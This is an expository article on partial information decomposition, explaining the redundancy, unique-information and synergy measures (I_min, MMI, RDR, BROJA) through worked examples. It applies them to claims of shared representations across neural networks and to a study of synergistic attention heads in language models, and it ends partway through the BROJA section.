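# Partial information decomposition and the measurement of shared representations

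## What a claim of shared representation leaves undetermined

Partial information decomposition (PID) divides the information that several variables carry about another variable into information they have in common, information that only one of them has, and information available only from a combination of them. Williams and Beer (2010) introduced the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, and researchers have since applied it to brain recordings, gene regulation, labour markets and artificial neural networks. The information in common has proved hard to define. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best.

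A similar difficulty affects claims about neural networks, such as the claim that two image models share the concept of a red square. The evidence for this claim comes from the models' representations, the lists of numbers (activations) that some layer of each network produces as images pass through it. The claim is incomplete without two sources, here the activations of each model over some set of images. It also needs a target, the variable that the information is about. The target could be a label that marks each image as "red square" or "not red square", or one that records colour and shape in full, and these two labels may lead to different conclusions. Finally, the claim needs a rule for calculating an amount of sharing from the sources and target.

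Published claims differ on the sources, the target and the rule for what counts as shared. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of objects and concluded that the models share a set of "universal dimensions". For each model, they used the activations in the second-to-last layer to compute the similarity of every pair of photographs, then decomposed the table of similarities into 50 dimensions, each a list of weights over the photographs. A dimension scores as universal to the extent that the other models have a dimension with its weight on the same photographs. The sources and the rule are explicit, but the score doesn't use a target. Human raters afterwards looked at the photographs with the highest weights and found a shared object or concept in 80 per cent of the highly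 universal dimensions.

Other papers use different rules for what counts as shared. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026), images and text share a concept only if its average squared activation is the same for both. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) looks for parallel displacements, where the step from one concept to another points the same way in both models. For pairs of language models, it reports an average similarity of 0.36 when comparing samples pointwise and 0.73 when comparing displacements. The models are the same in both comparisons, so the whole difference comes from the rule. PID requires the user to name a target and measures information in bits, which makes it a useful check on such claims, provided that someone can say what the shared part is.

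### Entropy and information on one table

A small example is enough to define the quantities involved. Suppose that every image shows a square or a circle, in red or blue, and that the four combinations occur equally often. The first network responds only to colour, and its activation X₁ is 1 for red and 0 for blue. The second responds only to shape, and its activation X₂ is 1 for a square and 0 for a circle. The target Y is 1 for a red square and 0 for everything else. Y is therefore the output of an AND gate with inputs X₁ and X₂, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

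| Image | Probability | X₁ (red?) | X₂ (square?) | Y (red square?) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entropy of a variable, H, is the average uncertainty about its value. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. To compute it, one takes the logarithm (to base 2) of one over each value's probability and averages the results, weighting each by that probability:

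H(Y) = ¼ · log₂ 4 + ¾ · log₂ (4/3) = 0.811 bits

The figure falls short of a full bit because a person who always guesses "no red square" is right three times out of four.

Mutual information, I, is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. If the colour network signals blue, the image is certainly not a red square and no uncertainty remains. If it signals red, the shape could still be either, and a full bit of uncertainty remains. Each signal comes up half the time, so the average uncertainty left over is 0.5 bits, and

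I(Y; X₁) = 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

By the same reasoning, the shape network also carries 0.311 bits about Y. Together the two networks determine Y, so their joint information I(Y; X₁, X₂) is the full 0.811 bits.

Conditional mutual information is the same reduction in uncertainty for a person who already knows something else. A person who knows the shape network's signal still has 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, and the colour network's signal removes all of it, so I(Y; X₁ | X₂) = 0.5 bits. The colour signal therefore gives more information to a person who already knows the shape signal (0.5 bits) than to one who doesn't (0.311 bits).

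Although the table gives every probability in the system, it is unclear whether the two networks share any of the 0.311 bits that each carries about red squares. They track properties that vary independently, which suggests that they share nothing. But "blue" and "circle" each rule out a red square, so a user sometimes learns exactly the same thing about the target from either network.

### Three equations for four unknowns

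With two sources, PID divides the joint information into four parts, or atoms. Redundancy (R) is the information about the target that each source carries. Unique information is what one source carries and the other does not, so there are two atoms of that kind, U₁ and U₂. Synergy (S) is the information available only from the sources taken together. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, define the atoms by the totals to which they belong. Redundancy belongs to the information of the first source, to that of the second, and to the joint information. A unique atom belongs to its own source's information and to the joint information, and synergy belongs to the joint information only. Written out, this gives:

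I(Y; X₁) = R + U₁

I(Y; X₂) = R + U₂

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

The three quantities on the left come straight from the probabilities. The right-hand side has four unknowns, so the equations have infinitely many solutions. Here are three of them for the red square, in bits:

| Redundancy | Unique to the colour network | Unique to the shape network | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
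| 0.100 | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.289 |
| 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The networks share no information about red squares in the top row, and all the information that either of them has in the bottom row. In *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) describe moving from one solution to another by subtracting some number of bits from each unique atom and adding that number to both redundancy and synergy. If no atom may be negative (local positivity), the solutions lie between two extremes, which for the AND gate are the top and bottom rows above. Van Santen and colleagues regard both extremes as defensible here, because the three known quantities don't determine whether the 0.311 bits in one source and the 0.311 bits in the other have the same content.

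One might hope to avoid the problem by reading the shared or the unique part off some quantity that information theory already supplies. Conditional mutual information looks like a natural candidate for unique information, because it measures what a source adds to the other. If one subtracts the second equation from the third, however, the result is

I(Y; X₁ | X₂) = U₁ + S,

which mixes unique information with synergy. Two extreme cases show how much this matters. In one, the first source is a copy of a one-bit target and the second is an unrelated coin toss. In the other, both sources are unrelated coin tosses and the target records whether they differ. Conditional mutual information is 1 bit in both. Yet in the former case the first source is sufficient by itself, and in the latter it is useless by itself.

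For redundancy the obvious candidate is co-information, the sum of the sources' separate information minus their joint information. The idea is that whatever the sources share gets counted twice in the sum, so the surplus should reveal it. But the equations give

I(Y; X₁) + I(Y; X₂) − I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R − S,

and synergy therefore cancels redundancy. For the red square, co-information is 0.311 + 0.311 − 0.811 = −0.189 bits. The sign tells a researcher that synergy exceeds redundancy, and nothing about how large either of them is. (Williams and Beer work with interaction information, which for two sources is the same quantity with its sign reversed.)

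Redundancy and synergy can cancel completely in co-information. For example, two networks might hold one bit in common and one private bit each, while the target consists of the common bit and a record of whether the private bits differ. The natural description of this system is that one bit is shared and another appears only when the networks are combined. Each network carries 1 bit about the target and the pair carries 2, so co-information is zero, as it would also be if there were neither redundancy nor synergy. The problem is worse with three sources. Williams and Beer compare three perfect copies of a one-bit target with three independent bits whose parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) is the target. The first system is pure redundancy and the second pure synergy, but interaction information is +1 bit for both.

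### The framework of Williams and Beer

No existing quantity is sufficient, so Williams and Beer add a redundancy measure, a formula that assigns a number of bits to the information about the target that any collection of sources shares. Given a choice of formula, subtraction yields all the other atoms.

The reasoning borrows from the algebra of sets, an analogy that Kolchinsky (2019) spells out in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*. If the information in each source is a region, redundancy is the overlap of the regions, unique information is the rest of each region, and synergy is the part of the joint information outside both regions. Kolchinsky insists that this is only an analogy. The combined size of two overlapping sets equals the sum of their sizes minus the overlap, but Kolchinsky sees no prior reason why information should obey that rule.

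Three requirements carry the analogy over into mathematics:

- Symmetry: the order in which one lists the sources makes no difference.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single source with itself is simply its mutual information with the target.
- Monotonicity: adding a source never increases redundancy, and leaves it unchanged if the new source contains everything that one of the others contains.

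The literature calls these the Williams and Beer axioms, although the 2010 article presents self-redundancy and monotonicity as properties of its own measure. By 2012 they had become a standard for other measures to meet. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012) show in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* that their rival measure satisfies them. Symmetry and self-redundancy have stayed uncontroversial, but the first half of monotonicity, that three networks cannot have more in common than two of them do, has not. Some later measures allow for sources that misinform, and under those measures the inequality can fail. Matthias and colleagues therefore include only the second half, the case of equality, in their definition of PID.

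That second half shortens the list of collections that need a value. A "source" may be a single variable or a group of variables considered jointly. The pair of variables carries everything the first variable carries, so the redundancy between the first variable and the pair is just the information in the first variable. One can therefore ignore every collection in which one member contains another. With two variables, only four collections remain: the two variables as separate sources, the first alone, the second alone, and the pair as one joint source.

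These four collections form a diamond, which Williams and Beer call the redundancy lattice. The collection containing the two variables as separate sources is at the bottom, and its value is the redundancy between them. The first and second variables are above it, on the left and right, and the joint source is at the top. A line upwards means that the higher position includes all the information in the lower one, so the values are cumulative. An atom equals the value at its position minus the sum of all the atoms below it.

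For the red square, let R be the unknown value at the bottom of the lattice. Self-redundancy gives the other three values: 0.311 on the left, 0.311 on the right and 0.811 at the top. The atom on each side, which is the unique information, is then 0.311 − R. Subtracting R and both unique atoms from 0.811 leaves 0.189 + R as the synergy. The axioms have thus determined everything except R, which is the number that a claim of sharing is about, so a researcher can adopt the framework without having said what sharing is. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), for example, constructs the whole lattice in its technical introduction with the redundancy function unspecified, and leaves the choice of a function to a separate step.

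The gap between the number of atoms and the number of equations widens with more sources. Three sources give 18 atoms and 7 equations, four give 166 and 15, and five give 7,579 and 31. For eight sources, Williams and Beer put the number of atoms above 5 × 10²². Many of the additional atoms are mixtures that two sources cannot produce, such as the information available either from the first source alone or from the second and third combined. A comparison of three models, or of two models and a person, already involves atoms like this.

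The atoms also depend on which variable is the target, so a claim that two models share a certain number of bits is incomplete unless it specifies the target. Mutual information is symmetric, so the colour network carries as much information about the label as the label carries about the colour network. Williams and Beer point out that their decomposition lacks this symmetry. In general, the synergy of two networks about a label differs from the synergy of the label and one network about the other network.

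### Three test cases

Researchers in this field argue largely from tiny example systems on which a good measure should give the right answer. Three of these systems come up often. The table gives their known quantities in bits and the redundancy consistent with the equations if no atom is negative.

| Test case | I(Y; X₁) | I(Y; X₂) | I(Y; X₁, X₂) | Co-information | Permitted redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
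| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | anything from 0 to 1 |

In the two-copy case, the target is a fair bit and both sources equal it. In exclusive-or, the sources are two independent fair bits, and the target is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Liardi and colleagues compare the two cases to sending a message in a pair of letters. Writing the same message in both letters sends it redundantly. Encrypting the message in one letter and putting the decryption instructions in the other sends it synergistically, because neither letter is useful alone. Requiring the atoms to be non-negative fully determines the decomposition in both cases, so they are useful for checking that a measure works but do little to help decide between measures that pass.

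Researchers disagree about whether the two sources in the two-bit copy share any information about the target. The sources are again two independent fair bits, but the target is now the pair of them. In the earlier example, the images and networks stay the same, but the label now records the full coloured shape (red square, red circle, blue square or blue circle) instead of a yes or no. The colour network and the shape network each supply one bit about the coloured shape.

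Many people's first answer is that the two networks share no information about the target, because one encodes the colour and the other encodes the shape. Kolchinsky describes this as the intuition that the two sources "provide completely different information" about the target. The equal amounts of information seem irrelevant, since two people who each know one telephone number need not know the same number. Liardi and colleagues add a time-series example in which two quantities each depend strongly on their own past and hardly at all on each other. If the two pasts are the sources and the joint future is the target, one would expect a great deal of unique information and very little redundancy. Some authors have turned this intuition into a formal requirement, called independent identity, that redundancy in the two-bit copy must be zero.

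The opposing view starts from the fact that information measures normally don't depend on how outcomes are named. A statistician could call the four outcomes A, B, C and D, and nobody could then tell from the target that it has a colour part and a shape part. It would be a set of four possibilities, with two sources that each eliminate two of them. Suppose the image is a red square. "Red" eliminates the blue square and the blue circle, and "square" eliminates the red circle and the blue circle. Both sources eliminate the blue circle, which looks like shared information even though the sources are independent.

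The renaming argument shows only that, if names are not to matter, no one can appeal to how the target is made up. The first camp can still appeal to the independence of the two sources, which is a feature of the probabilities and survives any renaming. With only two sources, a measure can ignore names and still set redundancy in the two-bit copy to zero. Proofs that these two requirements conflict, given certain others, need at least three sources.

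Another reason this test case has mattered so much is that its three known quantities are 1, 1 and 2 bits, the same as for the two networks with a common bit and a pair of private bits, where one shared bit seemed undeniable. Any measure that relies only on those three quantities must give both systems the same redundancy.

### What people mean by "redundancy"

The parties to this dispute may mean different things by "redundancy". In *What Is Redundancy?*, Bohm, Adami and Hintze (2026) argue that the difficulty is more conceptual than technical, and that the field uses one word for several relationships. They sort these into two classes, operational and informational redundancy.

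Operational redundancy concerns how useful sources are for prediction, and Bohm and colleagues define two forms of it. A source is conditionally irrelevant if it adds nothing to the others, so that its conditional mutual information with the target is zero in the data at hand. In their example, Bob loses his job after a merger because Alice already covers the work, and later hears that the company is in trouble because Alice has quit. Bob was irrelevant only while Alice was there. Sources are predictively redundant if they are interchangeable, so that any one of them can replace all of them. Two accountants with identical jobs are predictively redundant as long as at least one of them is always at work.

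Informational redundancy is duplicated content. Bohm and colleagues imagine a collection of an author's short stories and a novel that reprints one of them as its first chapter. Anyone who has read the story in one book already knows it when they reach it in the other. The preprint of *What Is Redundancy?* gives the three ideas everyday names: unnecessary redundancy (the Bob example), backup redundancy (the accountants) and duplication redundancy (the books).

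For two copies of one bit, the three ideas agree, since either source is superfluous given the other, either can replace the other, and their content is the same. In other cases, they differ. Bohm and colleagues construct a set of eight observations in which two inputs are statistically independent of each other but interchangeable for predicting the output, given a third input. They take this as proof that sources can be redundant for prediction with no content in common. The example is a little less clean than that, because the two inputs are independent as a pair but not given the third input. They agree in every observation in which the third input is on, and the output is never 1 when it is off.

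Bohm and colleagues also make the stronger claim that only informational redundancy can be a component of mutual information, and that independent sources therefore never have any. This would settle the case of the two-bit copy, whose sources are independent. But to measure duplicated content they postulate an object that contains exactly what two sources have in common, and they concede that for most systems no ordinary random variable fits this description. Their two operational definitions also fail to capture the intuition that the two-bit copy has redundancy, since neither source is superfluous and neither can replace the other. People who see redundancy there have a different operational idea in mind, such as the amount of information someone is sure to get whichever source they consult. Bohm and colleagues allow for this, and say that their list of definitions is not complete.

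Others reject the restriction to duplicated content. An older distinction separates source redundancy, which comes from correlations between the sources, from mechanistic redundancy, which can arise between independent sources because they relate to the target in a similar way. Kolchinsky aims to measure mechanistic redundancy. The choice affects whether the colour network and the shape network can share information about the original yes-or-no label for red squares. Bohm and colleagues hold that they cannot, because colour and shape vary independently. For a researcher interested in mechanistic redundancy, they can, because "blue" and "circle" each rule out a red square.

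## Measures that compare amounts of information

For a researcher who accepts that independent sources can share information, the simplest definition of the shared part is the amount that a person is sure to get from whichever source they consult. The least informative source sets this amount. Minimum mutual information (MMI) takes it as the redundancy:

R = minᵢ I(Y; Xᵢ)

For the red square, this gives 0.311 bits, the higher of the two extremes that non-negative atoms allow.

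A good argument for MMI is that it is an upper bound on every measure that satisfies self-redundancy and monotonicity, so if MMI is close to zero, none of those measures can show much sharing. MMI is also easy to compute because it needs only one number per source, and Liardi and colleagues cite this simplicity as a reason it is popular in applied work. For Gaussian data with a single-valued target, several rival measures give the same value as MMI.

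### One value of the target at a time

Mutual information is an average over the values of the target, and two sources can have the same average while being informative about different values. Williams and Beer therefore compare the sources one value at a time. Their measure, I_min, uses specific information, which is the average fall in surprise at a particular value y once the source is known:

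I(Y = y; X) = Σₓ p(x | y) · [log₂ 1/p(y) − log₂ 1/p(y | x)]

For each value, I_min takes the smallest specific information of any source, and then averages over the values:

I_min = Σ_y p(y) · minᵢ I(Y = y; Xᵢ)

An example from their article, restated in terms of networks, shows the difference from MMI. Suppose an image shows a circle, a square or a triangle with equal probability. One network detects only triangles and the other only squares. If the triangle network outputs "no triangle", two of the three possibilities remain, and the surprise at the true shape falls by log₂ 3 − log₂ 2 = 0.585 bits. If it outputs "triangle", only one possibility remains, and the surprise falls by log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

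| True shape | Triangle network (bits) | Square network (bits) | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |
| Square | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.585 |
| Triangle | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.585 |

I_min is therefore 0.585 bits. Each network also has 0.333 bits of unique information, and the synergy is 0.333 bits. Williams and Beer interpret the redundancy as narrowing three possibilities to two, which either network can do, and the unique information as each network's ability to identify one particular shape. MMI does not capture this distinction. Both networks carry 0.918 bits on average, so MMI counts all of it as shared and gives neither network any unique information.

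I_min never produces a negative atom, however many sources there are. For a single value of the target, each source has one number, so the sources can be ranked. Williams and Beer prove that this value's contribution to an atom is the smallest number at the atom's position in the lattice, minus the largest of the corresponding minimums directly below it. This difference can't be negative, so neither can the atom, which is an average of such differences. The same reasoning works for MMI, which uses one number per source for the target as a whole. Of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues examine, only three keep every atom non-negative for any number of sources: I_min, MMI and a more recent measure based on decisions.

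### Reachable decision regions

*Decomposing and Tracing Mutual Information by Quantifying Reachable Decision Regions* (Mages and Rohner, 2023) proposes a measure, RDR, that aims to keep the non-negative atoms of I_min while comparing more than a single number per source. Like I_min, RDR takes one value of the target at a time. It turns that value into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image is a red square. Any rule for answering from a source's signal has a true-positive rate (how often it answers yes when yes is correct) and a false-positive rate (how often it answers yes when no is correct). The pairs of rates that such rules can reach, including rules that toss a coin, form a region in the plane. This region ranges from the diagonal, where the two rates are equal, for a useless source to the whole unit square for a perfect one.

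If one source's region lies inside the other's, then the first source never does better in any decision about the question, and everything it carries counts as shared. If the regions cross, each source can do something that the other can't. RDR then draws the smallest convex shape around both regions. A person can reach any point in this shape by choosing between the sources, at random if need be, so Mages and Rohner credit the whole shape to the sources individually and none of it to synergy. The outline of a region determines its specific information, and for two sources

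shared = information in region 1 + information in region 2 − information in the shape around both.

Averaging over the target's values gives the redundancy.

RDR can give a different redundancy from I_min and MMI when the regions cross. For example, suppose the target is a fair bit. One network identifies it with certainty in half of the images and gives no signal in the rest. The other always gives an answer and is right 89 per cent of the time. Each carries 0.5 bits about either value, so I_min and MMI both count all 0.5 bits as shared. But the first network can find half of the positive cases with no false positives, which the second cannot do. At a false-positive rate of 11 per cent, the second finds 89 per cent of the positive cases and the first only 61 per cent. The shape around both regions holds 0.62 bits, so RDR gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.62 = 0.38 bits of redundancy.

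Mages, Anastasiadi and Rohner (2024), in *Non-Negative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the target into yes-or-no questions, which lets them prove that no atom is negative for any number of sources. They explain that when sources are ranked by their usefulness in decisions about a two-valued target, any two sources have a unique greatest lower bound and a unique least upper bound. This can fail for targets with three or more values. *Empirical Nonnegative Finite-Resolution MAR-PID for Continuous Variables* (2026) applies the same construction to continuous data.

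### Equal amounts and equal content

All three measures find a full bit of sharing in the two-bit copy, where the colour network and the shape network are independent and the target is the coloured shape. Suppose that the image is a red square. Its probability is 1/4, so the initial surprise is 2 bits. The signal "red" leaves two equally likely possibilities and a surprise of 1 bit, so the colour network's specific information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The signal "square" also leaves two possibilities, and the shape network's specific information is 1 bit as well. The smaller of the two is 1 bit. The other three coloured shapes give the same result, and hence

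I_min = 4 · ¼ · 1 = 1 bit.

Each network provides 1 bit, so MMI, the smaller of the two amounts, is 1 bit. For RDR, the task is to tell whether the image is a red square. The colour network signals "red" for every red square and for one in three of the other images, and the shape network signals "square" at the same rates. Their regions coincide, so the whole bit is shared. Subtracting it leaves no unique information in either network and 2 − 1 = 1 bit of synergy.

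Harder, Salge and Polani object to this result in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*. They argue that the two sources give the same amount of information but that its content differs. "Red" leaves the red square and the red circle as candidates, while "square" leaves the red square and the blue square. The two sources change the probabilities by equal amounts in different directions, and I_min records only the amounts. They propose an additional requirement, the identity property, under which redundancy must equal the mutual information between the sources if the target is a copy of both. For independent sources this is zero.

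Defenders of the one-bit answer can reply with the renaming argument. Its formal version, re-encoding invariance, requires that relabelling a variable's values one to one changes nothing. Under this requirement, the coloured shape is a four-valued variable with no parts, and the two networks give equally strong evidence for each of its values.

Even with the shapes renamed A, B, C and D, however, the networks differ in what they reveal about groups of values. "Is it A or B?" is a valid question about a four-valued variable, and if A and B are the red shapes, the colour network's output settles it while the shape network's output gives no information about it. I_min and RDR miss this difference because they compare the networks on one value at a time, and MMI doesn't compare them on particular values at all. Oddly, by these measures the networks share no information about colour and none about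 shape, but a full bit about the two together.

One could also repair MMI directly. Liardi and colleagues describe Goodwell and Kumar's rescaled version, which shrinks redundancy towards co-information (or zero, if co-information is negative) as the dependence between the sources weakens. It gives zero for both the two-bit copy and the red square. However, it only covers two sources, and for three or more, no measure can satisfy independent identity, re-encoding invariance and non-negativity of atoms together.

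The one-bit answer is awkward for claims about shared concepts. A researcher using any of these measures could correctly report that the colour network and the shape network share all their information about coloured shapes, and that neither has any unique information. Most readers would take this to mean that the networks represent the same thing. MMI counts information as shared especially readily, because it can never assign unique information to both networks. If two models carry equal amounts of information about a label, MMI counts all of it as shared, even if the models succeed on entirely different images.

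The level of detail in the label can also reverse the result. Suppose that half of the images are photographs and half are drawings. One network reads colour correctly in photographs and guesses at random in drawings, and the other does the opposite. If the target is only the colour, red or blue, each network carries 0.189 bits, all of which is shared under all three measures. If the label also records whether the image is a photograph, I_min and RDR fall to zero, because only one network is informative for each kind of image. MMI rises to 0.5 bits. Liardi and colleagues report a similar early complaint about I_min, that it is strange for sources to share less when there is more to know.

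All three measures depend only on how each network relates to the target, not on how the two networks relate to each other. Testing the networks on separate samples of images would give the same redundancy, apart from sampling error. A large value is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept. An MMI value near zero is much stronger evidence against one, because of the ceiling described above.

### Synergy among attention heads

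These measures are still in use. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied one of them to attention heads, the components of a language model that gather information from earlier parts of the text. They had open models generate 100 tokens in response to each of 60 prompts, which ranged from grammar corrections to short stories. At every token they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector, which gave a series of numbers for each head. For one model, DeepSeek V2 Lite, they used expert modules instead of heads.

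Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then analyzed the heads in pairs. For each pair, the sources are the two heads' activity at one token, and the target is their activity at the next. Integrated information decomposition, an extension of PID for such time series, splits the information into 16 atoms according to how the two heads hold it at each token. The researchers kept two of these atoms, the information that is redundant at both tokens and the information that is synergistic at both. They averaged each atom over all pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads on both averages, and subtracted one rank from the other.

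Heads in the middle layers were relatively synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers relatively redundant, in models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In training snapshots of Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually. Disabling heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than disabling them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding it to random or redundant heads. Reinforcement learning on one small Qwen model worked better when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads. The advantage was about 1.4 standard deviations over a random half and 5 over the redundant half, with five runs of each. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

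It is unclear which redundancy function the study used to obtain these results. Its methods section gives the formula for I_min, but in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a position paper from October 2026, Riedl and Rosas say the study used MMI. Rosas is an author of both papers. The study's formula sums over discrete values, whereas the lengths of output vectors are continuous, which perhaps favours MMI. The two measures agree for Gaussian data with a single-valued target, but the target here is a pair of heads, so that agreement doesn't settle the matter.

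Either way, the set-up resembles the two-bit copy. If two heads never interact and each keeps a private random bit from one token to the next, their joint future is a copy of both sources. I_min and MMI then give one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy, while a measure that satisfies independent identity gives zero for both. This calculation is for ordinary PID, and the study's finer atoms could behave differently, but they too depend on the redundancy function. The calculation also applies directly to the position paper's test of "emergence capacity", which checks for positive synergy between two components about their joint future. Two unconnected components can pass that test if synergy is measured with MMI.

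Riedl and Rosas defend this kind of work but concede that MMI may be unsuitable outside the Gaussian case and that it can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. In their view, the theory doesn't determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure, so researchers should justify each choice and check that the results hold under other choices. They point out that the synergistic core appears both for attention heads and for expert modules. For a related experiment on groups of AI agents, they cite agreement between I_min and MMI. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two measures give the same answer in the case that critics dispute. The experiment's null model, which accounts for each agent's dependence on its own past, is a more relevant safeguard.

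Their best argument uses MMI only as a ceiling on redundancy. In a study of people working with an AI, users improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone. On those questions the AI's own answers carry almost no information about the outcome, so redundancy must be close to zero under any non-negative measure that stays within the ceiling. The synergy estimate therefore hardly depends on the choice of measure. In the attention-head study, the ceiling is not close to zero, so the estimate can depend more on that choice. Redundancy and synergy rise together in an ordinary two-source decomposition, so MMI gives the highest synergy that the ceiling allows.

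The results of disabling and retraining heads show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but it is less certain that they matter because of synergy. The comparison groups were random heads from the whole model and the most redundant heads, so the effect could come partly from the top-ranked heads' position in the middle layers. The ranking is also relative, so a head near the top may not have more synergy than redundancy in bits. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the use of the output vector's length a simplification, since two outputs of equal length can point in different directions. The redundancy in this study is information about the heads' own future activity, not about any concept.

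## Measures that ask what each source can be used for

A colour network and a shape network can carry the same number of bits about an image and still be useful for different tasks. Some researchers therefore define sharing by what a person can do with each source. In *Quantifying unique information*, Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) start from unique information. They argue that if a source has any, there must be a way to extract it, and so a situation in which a person with that source does better than a person with the other. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes this as a game in which Alice, who sees only one source, must be able to prove that she has information the other source lacks.

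Bertschinger and colleagues consider a decision problem, which consists of the probabilities of the target's values, a list of possible actions, and a reward for each combination of action and value. A person sees a source's signal and takes the action with the highest expected reward. A source has unique information if and only if a person using it would earn a higher average reward than a person using the other source in at least one decision problem.

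Two networks from the previous section, which each carry 0.5 bits about a fair bit, show how this differs from counting bits. The selective network answers with certainty for half of the images and gives no answer for the rest, while the fallible network always answers and is right 89 per cent of the time. Suppose that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one has no penalty. A person using the selective network guesses when it gives no answer and is right 75 per cent of the time overall, so the fallible network is better. Now suppose that a wrong answer loses ten points and that the person may pass. The selective network then earns half a point per image. Following the fallible network's answers would lose an average of 0.21 points per image, so a person using it should always pass and earns nothing. Each network is better in one of the games, so each has unique information.

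The definition covers every possible reward, so it doesn't depend on the choice of task. It also avoids the weakness of I_min in the two-bit copy. A reward can depend on any grouping of the target's values, so the colour network wins a bet on the two red shapes and the shape network wins a bet on the two squares. Both networks therefore have unique information, whatever the values are called. The definition also makes claims of sharing refutable, since one winning bet disproves the claim that a source has no unique information.

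### The Blackwell order

A theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s removes the need to check every possible reward. It is enough to check whether adding noise to one source can reproduce the statistics of the other.

Suppose that the target is a colour, red or blue with equal probability. One network reports it correctly 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent of the time. If someone takes the better network's reports and reverses one in eight of them at random, the result is wrong with probability 0.9 · 0.125 + 0.1 · 0.875 = 0.2. It is therefore right 80 per cent of the time, exactly like the weaker network, which makes the weaker network a degraded version of the better one. In general, X₂ is a degraded version of X₁ if some noise process λ satisfies

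p(x₂ | y) = Σ λ(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₁ | y)

for every signal x₂ and every target value y, where the sum runs over the signals x₁.

Blackwell's theorem states that adding noise to X₁ can reproduce X₂'s statistical relationship to the target if and only if a person who sees X₁ can do at least as well as a person who sees X₂ in every decision problem. If adding noise can do this, the person who sees X₁ can add it and then act as the person who sees X₂ would, so they can do at least as well. Statisticians call this ranking the Blackwell order. It doesn't depend on how common each value of the target is, as long as every value is possible.

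A source that is lower in the order never carries more mutual information than one above it, but a source that carries no more information than another is not always below it. For example, the selective and the fallible networks carry equal information, and neither is above the other. The order therefore leaves many pairs of sources unranked, namely those in which both sources have unique information.

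The weaker network in the colour example carries 0.278 bits and the better one 0.531. Under the decision-based definition, the weaker network has no unique information, so all of its 0.278 bits are shared and the better network has 0.253 bits to itself. The weaker network can still help someone who already has the better one. If the two networks make their errors independently, the pair carries 0.636 bits, and the 0.105 bits beyond what the better network carries alone count as synergy. The weaker network has no unique information because its statistical relationship to the target is the same as that of a noisy copy of the better network, even if it isn't actually such a copy.

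### BROJA

The Blackwell order shows whether unique information is zero, but not how many bits there are if it isn't. Whether one source beats another in a decision problem depends only on how each source relates to the target. To get a number, Bertschinger and colleagues assume that the amounts of unique information and redundancy also depend only on these two relationships. A researcher can then calculate R, U₁ and U₂ from how often each signal of X₁ occurs with each value of Y, and the same for X₂. How the two sources relate to each other affects only the synergy.

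The measure follows from this pairs-only assumption in a few steps. Consider all the joint distributions of Y, X₁ and X₂ that agree with the data on the pair (Y, X₁) and on the pair (Y, X₂). By assumption, R, U₁ and U₂ are the same in all of them. In each, the joint information is R + U₁ + U₂ + S. If synergy is never negative, the sum R + U₁ + U₂ can't exceed the joint information in any of these distributions, including the one in which it is smallest. Subtracting I(Y; X₂), which equals R + U₂ and doesn't vary, gives an upper limit on the unique information of the first source:

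U₁ ≤ min I′(Y; X₁ | X₂)

Here I′ is the conditional mutual information in one of the permitted distributions, and the minimum is over all of them.

Bertschinger and colleagues set U₁ equal to this limit. With any lower value, one could sometimes prove that synergy exists from the two pairs alone. They find this unnatural, since synergy is supposed to arise from how the variables depend on one another jointly. The measure is known as BROJA, after the initials of its five authors. Griffith and Koch reached the same formula independently, and researchers have since used it in areas such as distillation, where a small network learns from a larger one.

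Three familiar cases show how the search works.

In the two-bit copy, the target is the coloured shape, which determines both signals. A red square always produces "red" from the colour network and "square" from the shape network. The real joint distribution is therefore the only one consistent with the pairs, so no search is needed. A person who knows the shape still learns a full bit from the colour, so U₁ = 1, and U₂ = 1 for the same reason. That leaves 1 − 1 = 0 bits of redundancy and 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits of synergy.

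In exclusive-or, each source taken separately is independent of the target. Three independent coin tosses would give the same distribution for each source-target pair, so they are among the permitted distributions. When the tosses are independent, no variable carries information about the others, so the minimum and the unique information are both zero. The redundancy is also zero, and the whole bit is synergy.

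For the yes-or-no label "red square", the colour network and the shape network have the same statistical relationship to the target, so one permitted distribution makes their signals identical on every image. Under that distribution, a person who knows one signal learns nothing from the other, so the unique information is zero.

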